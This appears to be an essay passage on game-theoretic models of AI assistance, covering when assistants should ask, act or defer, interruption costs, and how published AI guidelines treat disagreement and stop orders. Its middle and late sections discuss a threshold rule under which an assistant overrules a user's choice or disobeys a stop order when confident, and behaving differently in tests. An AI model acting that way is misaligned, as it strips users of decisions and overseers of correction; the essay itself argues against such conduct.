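If both users are honest, the assistant chooses B. If the first user pretends that A is worth 1 and the other options are worth nothing, A appears to have the highest total, so the assistant chooses A. The first user's payoff then rises from 0.4 to 0.6, while the real total falls from 0.9 to 0.6.

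Fickinger and colleagues adapt Allan Gibbard's 1973 theorem about voting. Their version applies when showing the assistant a preference has little effect on the user's own payoff. In that case, an assistant whose rule involves no chance has only two ways to give every user a strategy that is best whatever the others do. It can limit itself to two possible outcomes or let one user decide everything.

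Lying is less attractive in another of the paper's models, where users repeatedly choose options for themselves and receive the payoffs before the assistant makes one final choice for everybody. Each false demonstration gives the user a lower payoff in that round but can influence only the assistant's final choice. The first user in the table loses at least 0.2 each time they demonstrate anything other than A. By the paper's bound, if this user gives more than 30 demonstrations, choosing A less than 90 per cent of the time is always worse for them than choosing it every time.

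Honest demonstrations can still leave out what the assistant needs to know. A user who always chooses A never shows that B is nearly as good, so the assistant may miss the best compromise. To address this, the assistant in the paper's last method refuses to carry out an option that the same user has already chosen, which encourages users to choose their next preference. Even then, the assistant learns the order of their preferences but not the strength. Typed requests are easier to exaggerate than demonstrations, because writing "urgent" takes no effort. An assistant that schedules meetings for a whole office should therefore not assume that such words are accurate.

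### What the common-payoff model is still good for

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* defends simplified models as a way to identify the parts of a problem that matter. For assistance, a common payoff isolates the information problem. Two players with opposite swipe codes fail even though they want the same thing, so changing their incentives would not help. The common-payoff game is also a benchmark for measuring other losses. In the answer-length example with two messages, the user's average squared loss is 0.041, compared with 0 when the assistant shares the user's aim and communication is perfect. About a quarter of that loss comes directly from the assistant's different aim, and the rest from what the user can no longer communicate.

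This defends the model well as a benchmark, but less well as a guide to how an assistant should behave. Some of the behaviour that follows from the model is helpful only if the user can trust the assistant's aims. For example, an assistant that shares the user's payoff may remove incompatible software versions from a list, but the user would see an equally short list if the assistant had removed the versions that earn the provider least.

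Different beliefs can have much the same effect as different payoffs. If a user doubts that a folder has a backup and the assistant thinks it probably does, they may disagree about deleting the folder even if they agree on the value of every outcome. The same paper acknowledges that such differences undermine its guarantees and leaves them to future work.

A designer can start with a common payoff and then check whether adding the provider's interest changes what the assistant does. In the original folder example, if there is a backup, deleting has an expected payoff of 8.2 and archiving has 5.8. If storage fees make archiving worth an extra 3 points to the provider, an assistant that counts those points will archive the files, and the user will lose 2.4 points on average. Without a backup, archiving was already the better choice, so the fees don't change what the assistant does.

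## Whether the models tell designers how assertive to be

Suppose a provider sets its own interests aside and wants an assistant that serves the user as well as possible. A designer might then hope to take the right level of assertiveness directly from a model. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. The designer can estimate the payoffs, including what each mistake loses and how much a question bothers the user.
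2. The user model is accurate enough to infer intent from actions and to predict how users respond to help.
3. Users will play their half of the equilibrium the designer has in mind.
4. The designer can compute a policy close to the best one.

If all four are true, the designer doesn't need to decide separately how assertive the assistant should be, because the best policy already specifies when to act, ask or defer. If some are only roughly true, a model may still give correct general guidance, such as being more cautious when harm is hard to undo, without giving the correct threshold, such as acting only above a probability of 0.83.

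### How exact the payoffs must be

Setting the payoffs is the last of Gori and colleagues' eight modelling steps. The estimated payoffs will usually be wrong, but some errors matter much more than others.

In the folder example without a backup, seven in ten users want the files deleted. The right action gains 10 points, wrongly archiving loses 6, and wrongly deleting loses 30. Now suppose users differ in how much a question bothers them. Half lose 1 point by answering it, and the other half, who are busy, lose 5.

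If the assistant asks everyone, the average payoff is 10 − 3 = 7. If it always archives without asking, the average is 5.8. The best policy is to ask only the users who lose 1 point when asked, and to archive for the busy ones. The first group then gets 9 and the second gets 5.8, for an average of 7.4. The table also includes assistants that try to follow this policy but have one fact or estimate wrong.

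| Assistant | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Adapts to each user, with correct estimates | 7.4 |
| Asks everyone | 7.0 |
| Never asks, always archives | 5.8 |
| Adapts, but thinks wrongly deleting loses only 15 points | 7.4 |
| Adapts, but thinks nine users in ten want deletion | 5.0 |
| Adapts, but wrongly assumes there is a backup | 5.0 |
| Never asks, and wrongly assumes there is a backup | 1.0 |

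Halving the estimated loss from a wrong deletion doesn't change the policy, which is the same for any estimate above 14 points. It is also the same for any probability assigned to "delete" between 1/6 and 5/6. The mistake about the backup is far more harmful because it makes the assistant delete files for the busy users. Checking the file system is therefore more useful here than refining the payoffs.

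Adapting to each user also requires the assistant to know who is busy. If it classifies users correctly with probability a, the average payoff is 5.4 + 2a. Asking everyone yields 7.0, so adapting is better only if a is above 0.8.

The direction of the advice is much more reliable than these figures. In the threshold rule, a larger loss from wrongly acting always raises the threshold, whatever the other values are. A designer who knows only that losing files is worse than leaving unwanted ones behind can still conclude that deletion needs stronger evidence than archiving.

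But an assistant can be more cautious without asking more questions. Once archiving is its best guess, an answer is worth 4.2 points whether a wrong deletion would lose 14 points or 14,000. The severity of the harm determines whether the assistant may delete without asking. If it may not, the value of a question depends on how much the leftover files would bother the user. When a harmless alternative exists, an assistant that keeps asking more often as the stakes rise interrupts people needlessly.

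### How much an interruption bothers people

The burden of an interruption is probably the hardest of these payoffs to guess, and recent studies of *proactive* assistants, which offer help without being asked, suggest why.

*Assistance or Disruption?* (2025) examines a programming assistant that stepped in when it detected certain events in the code editor, such as the programmer finishing a block of code or running the program. Programmers engaged with 212 of its 398 interventions (53.3 per cent), for instance by replying or adapting the suggested code. Another 48 (12.1 per cent) disrupted their work, and they ignored or didn't notice the remaining 138 (34.7 per cent).

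These counts don't show whether the assistant should have been more or less forward. If a programmer gains some amount g from help they engage with and loses nothing from help they ignore, the interventions were worthwhile overall as long as the average loss from a disruption was less than 212 ÷ 48 = 4.4 times g. If programmers also lose a quarter of g from ignored help, because they glance at it, the limit falls to 3.7. A broken train of thought could easily be worse than that for one programmer and trivial for another. Engagement is also an imperfect sign of benefit, since someone may reply to a message they would rather not have received.

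The figures are more useful for deciding when to intervene. Programmers engaged with 73.1 per cent of interventions after a change to several lines, 69.2 per cent after they wrote a comment, and 66.7 per cent after they ran the program. All three rates are higher than the overall rate, which suggests that an assistant should wait for a natural break before offering help.

For writers, good timing was harder to tie to a specific event. In *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (2026), participants called the timing good when the help matched what they were trying to do at that moment. The burden of an interruption therefore depends partly on the user's intent, which the assistant is unsure about. Horvitz's method captures this, as a single figure for the burden could not, by giving asking one value when the user wants the help and another when the user doesn't.

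Writers were also more willing to open suggestions than to let the assistant carry them out. They were most comfortable letting it do so when they had a clear direction, and more hesitant when the suggestion was meant to make them think. So a user may want an assistant that is proactive but not at all assertive.

The suggestions in that study appeared as small icons at the side and faded if the writer ignored them, which participants found unintrusive. A designer can use the same idea to avoid guessing who is busy. In the folder example, the assistant could archive the files and show a small note offering to delete them permanently. Users who wanted to keep the files can ignore the note and get 10. Users who wanted deletion will respond even if they are busy, because 9 or 5 is better than the 4 they get from archiving. The average payoff is:

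0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × (9 + 5) ÷ 2 = 7.9

This is higher than the 7.4 from asking exactly the right users, and the assistant does not have to estimate anyone's burden because users supply that information by deciding whether to respond. The higher figure assumes that everyone sees the note and that glancing at it takes no effort. If more than about 24 per cent of users miss it, the average drops below 7.4. The method also needs a default that does little harm, as archiving does here.

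### Who should control the setting

*How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (2026) compares two ways of delivering help with a problem. Some participants pressed a button when they wanted the assistant to make some moves, while others received its help on a timer. The two groups reported feeling similarly in control. People with the button liked choosing how many moves the assistant made, and people with the timer liked choosing how often it stepped in and how far it went. Letting the assistant act unprompted seems to matter less to people when they have chosen how it will do so.

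Some participants with the timer praised the assistant for stepping in when they were stuck, although the help came at intervals they could set themselves. A user's impression of good timing is therefore weak evidence that an assistant can recognise a good moment to help.

Programmers in a five-day field study, *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (2026), also wanted to control the type of suggestions and how detailed they were. The study recommends letting users set the timing, frequency and type, while the assistant learns from explicit feedback and from behaviour. This advice is sensible, but it is based on what participants reported rather than on measurements of their work. Their existing familiarity with the maker's programming tools, and their use of the proactive feature inside a larger assistant, may have affected their opinions of it.

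Another reason for a user setting is that only the user knows how much an interruption bothers them, just as only the user knows the intent. Horvitz's LookOut let users set the thresholds in 1999. A designer still has to choose a default for people who never open the settings. One setting should probably not cover everything, since a user who wants fewer questions about filing email may not want fewer questions about permanent deletion.

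### Users who don't follow good advice

Even if the payoffs are right, the assistant still needs a model of how users behave, and small differences between people can mislead it. In *Assistance or Disruption?*, writing a comment was one of the best cues for offering help, but different programmers used comments and cursor selections for different purposes, and the assistant misread some of them.

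Limiting an assistant to suggestions does not always avoid this problem, even though the user can turn down any that don't help. Dieckow and Murena (2026) show in *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* that correct suggestions can leave a user worse off than no help at all.

In their example, the user chooses left or right. Going left ends the task with a payoff of 0.5. Going right leads to a second choice, where right has a payoff of 1 and left has a payoff of −1. The best route is to go right twice. An inexperienced user working alone would go left at once, and would pick at random if they reached the second choice.

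Now an assistant suggests "right" each time. The user accepts each suggestion with probability α and otherwise does what they would have done alone. At the second choice, the expected payoff is α, because the user follows the advice with that probability and otherwise breaks even on average. The expected payoff from the start is:

α × α + (1 − α) × 0.5

The payoff is more than 0.5 only if α is above 1/2. If the user accepts a quarter of the suggestions (α = 0.25), it is about 0.44, because the assistant sometimes persuades them to take the riskier route and then fails to guide them along it. At α = 0.75 it is 0.69. Advice to move a project to a new tool has the same structure if a half-finished move is worse than keeping the old tool. The assistant should recommend the move only to someone likely to follow the remaining steps.

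Dieckow and Murena find the best advice by solving a modified version of the task, in which each suggestion takes effect only with probability α and the user otherwise follows their own habits. They prove that if the assistant knows the user's habits and acceptance rate, the resulting advice never leaves the user worse off on average.

An assistant that has just met the user doesn't know these things, so it starts with a belief about them and updates it by Bayes' rule after each action. The calculation allows for the fact that the user might have done the same thing anyway. Suppose the user is equally likely to be someone who accepts 80 per cent of suggestions or someone who accepts 20 per cent. If they follow a suggestion that they would never have chosen alone, the probability that they are the more receptive kind rises from 0.5 to 0.8. If they would have chosen it half the time without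 advice, the probability rises only to 0.6.

Dieckow and Murena tested the method with simulated users walking across a grid to a target. Reaching the target was worth 1, each step subtracted 0.01, and some landmarks attracted or repelled the user for no good reason.

- With known users, across 20 random sets of likes and dislikes, the adapted advice earned more on average than the task-optimal advice and varied less. The difference was greatest when users seldom accepted suggestions.
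- With unknown users in an environment that had strongly repellent areas, the learning assistant clearly beat task-optimal advice when α was 0.3 or less, and did as well as an assistant that knew the user from the start.
- With users who moved at random, which the method did not expect, it did about as well as task-optimal advice.

The most damaging error was a large overestimate of how often the user would accept. Designers who are unsure should therefore assume that users will follow less of the advice than they ought to, though here too the result doesn't show how much less. The experiments involved no people, and Dieckow and Murena describe the grid as a toy environment, so the figure of 0.3 doesn't apply to a real product.

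### Advice that wears out its welcome

So far, α has not depended on how often the assistant speaks. In *When not to help*, Steyvers and Mayer (2025) model users who pay less attention to an assistant that keeps telling them what they already know, as a driver might ignore a car that warns of a collision every time it enters the garage.

Their simulated user makes a series of decisions in familiar and unfamiliar situations. Without advice, the user is always right in familiar situations and right 30 per cent of the time in unfamiliar ones. The assistant's advice is always correct, but the user follows it with a probability called *engagement*. Each needless piece of advice reduces engagement by 30 per cent. Advice that prevents a mistake closes 30 per cent of the gap to full engagement, and so does any mistake the user makes without advice or after ignoring it.

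These rules make redundant advice very harmful. Five redundant messages in a row reduce engagement from 1 to 0.17, and twenty reduce it to less than 0.001, so the user hardly listens when an unfamiliar situation then arises.

The assistant can see which kind of situation the user is in and whether each decision was correct, but it can't see the user's engagement, so its problem is a POMDP. It keeps a belief over 20 possible levels of engagement and looks several steps ahead before deciding whether to speak. In a run of 100 decisions that switched between familiar and unfamiliar situations every 20 steps, users were right 91 per cent of the time with this assistant, 85 per cent with one that always gave advice, and 77 per cent with none.

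Steyvers and Mayer also varied their assumptions in further simulations, in which the situation changed at random. This table gives some of the results, as the percentage of correct decisions:

| Assumption | Planned advice | Constant advice | No advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | 86.6 | 83.6 | 65.1 |
| Engagement changes by 10 per cent at a time | 87.0 | 80.9 | 65.1 |
| User alone is right 70 per cent of the time in unfamiliar situations | 89.4 | 88.9 | 85.0 |
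| User alone is right 80 per cent of the time in familiar situations | 78.2 | 78.2 | 55.1 |

In the last row, the best plan is to give advice every time. Across all the settings tested, staying silent at the right times gained between zero and about six percentage points over constant advice. A designer who copied the rule "stay silent in familiar situations" would be right in some of these settings and wrong in others.

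Steyvers and Mayer note that earlier methods, such as Horvitz's, required someone to set an explicit penalty for giving too much advice. In their model the penalty arises because a user who stops listening makes more mistakes later. This explains the penalty better, but instead of guessing how annoying a message is, the designer must now know how quickly needless messages reduce the user's attention. Steyvers and Mayer had no behavioural data for estimating that rate, and they leave such tests to future research.

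### Whether users will play along

The assistant's policy may be best only if users respond to it as intended, and earlier experiments had mixed results on whether they will. People quickly found the best point in Isa and colleagues' game, which had only one equilibrium. But many of the cooks in Malik and colleagues' experiment said they acted much the same with two quite different assistants.

Dieckow and Murena avoid the question by estimating what the user actually does and responding to that, so neither player has to expect anything of the other. This works as long as the user's behaviour doesn't change. In one of their simulations, the acceptance rate decayed over time and the assistant was also given the option of saying nothing. It saved its suggestions for the most critical moments, but it still needed information about the decay to do so.

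Letting users choose the setting helps here too. Somebody who has told the assistant to ask before any deletion it can't reverse knows that if it deletes something without asking, the deletion can be reversed. Policies that rely on users working out what the assistant's signals mean are much riskier. A designer can reasonably assume that people know what "delete" means, but needs to test whether they understand a fading icon.

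Computing the policy is less of an obstacle than it used to be, at least for well-defined tasks like the building game in which AssistanceZero helped people. Adapting to individuals takes more computation. Dieckow and Murena report that their method may have to train a new policy at every step, although storing earlier policies reduces this. Faster computers will ease that problem, but a designer will still need another way to learn how much a particular user minds being interrupted.

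### What developers ask of their models

The makers of general-purpose assistants can't measure payoffs for every task users might request, so they describe the behaviour they want in words. Anthropic does this in a constitution for its Claude models. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, does it in its Model Spec, which it revised in October 2026.

Much of this guidance has the same form as the threshold rule. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith) calls for Claude to ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous, but counts needless questions during simple tasks as a fault. It also states that an unhelpful response is never automatically safe. In the game-theoretic model, this means that wrongly holding back incurs a loss and that a question must be worth the interruption.

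OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* calls for models to use good judgment when instructions don't cover a situation, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. Mowshowitz (2026) reviews the changes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. When a request is ambiguous, OpenAI wants the model to cover the possible readings if it can, and to ask for clarification or offer a safer alternative where necessary. Archiving a folder instead of deleting it would be one such alternative.

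Another rule Mowshowitz quotes requires the model to treat the side effects of its actions as real, even if it seems to be in a simulation or a test. One reason is that, if care wastes 1 point in a test and carelessness loses 100 points in the real world (the numbers are invented), the model should be careless only if it is more than 99 per cent sure that it is in a test. OpenAI's rule is stricter, because only an explicit instruction can set it aside, however sure the model is.

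The two companies depart further from the threshold rule when the assistant and the user disagree.

| Situation | Threshold rule | Askell and Carlsmith on Claude | OpenAI's Spec, according to Mowshowitz |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request is unclear | Ask if the answer is worth more than the interruption | Ask if the ambiguity is genuine, without needless check-ins | Cover several readings, ask, or offer a safer option |
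| The user seems to be making a mistake | Overrule the user if sure enough | Voice concerns, then respect the user's choice | Help the user reflect, without deciding for them |
| Somebody with authority orders a stop | Obey unless sure enough that the order is wrong | Don't undermine the order, even if confident | Support correction and shutdown |

OpenAI gives the example of a user who wants to send an angry email and might regret it. The model can point this out, and the threshold rule also supports a warning, since it is quick and may change the user's mind. Suppose the user reads the warning and insists, but the assistant still estimates a 95 per cent chance of regret. If sending a regrettable email loses 30 points and wrongly holding one back loses 6, the expected loss is 28.5 from sending and only 0.3 from holding back, so the rule favours holding the email back. OpenAI wants the model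 to leave the decision to the user, and not to treat a forecast of what someone may eventually decide as a decision they have already made.

A designer could try to reproduce this result by subtracting points whenever the assistant overrules its user. The penalty would have to exceed 28.2 points here, and be larger for an email with more at stake. No fixed penalty would work in every case, so respect for the user's choice is a limit on what the assistant may do rather than another payoff to weigh. Askell and Carlsmith likewise refer to the user's right to make decisions within their own life and purview. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way the model thinks is poor, the model can object but should try to fix it that way.

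OpenAI says it wants models to follow a chain of command because it values human autonomy and intellectual freedom, and because a model that obeyed only the instructions OpenAI considered good for society would make the company a judge of morality for everyone who uses it. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. An assistant can use expected payoff to judge which decision is likely to turn out best, but not to determine who is entitled to make it.

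The reason for obeying an order to stop is closer to game theory. Askell and Carlsmith argue that imperfect training might leave a model with harmful values or mistaken views, and that people must be able to correct it. The model should obey even when it is confident that it is right, because the same flawed training may have produced that confidence. Carey's example of an assistant with a wrong sign in its payoff function supports the same conclusion, as does the earlier finding that an overconfident assistant loses far more than an underconfident one when its user is reliable.

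They also prefer firm rules to judgment when errors are so severe that people need to be able to predict and evaluate the model's behaviour, when the model's judgment may not be robust, and when flexibility would invite manipulation. A rule such as "never delete without confirmation" may have a slightly lower expected payoff than a well-tuned threshold, but anyone can check afterwards whether the assistant followed it. It is much harder to check whether the assistant was right to assign a probability of 0.84. A company that has to answer for mistakes therefore has a good reason to accept some unnecessary questions.

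The guidelines also differ in what a user can waive. OpenAI's revision lets users explicitly override the instruction to control and communicate side effects, a change Mowshowitz regrets. The change fits a model with one user and one payoff, since a user who doesn't mind side effects should be able to say so, but it fits less well when the side effects fall on a colleague who shares the user's folder. Askell and Carlsmith don't want the AI to take actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm, even at a user's request.

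None of this guidance gives a number for how sure the model should be before it acts. Worked examples could show this, but Mowshowitz criticises many of the new ones in OpenAI's Spec because several considerations point to the same answer, so they are little help with difficult cases. A better example would be a folder with no backup, where seven in ten users want the files deleted but the assistant should still ask first.
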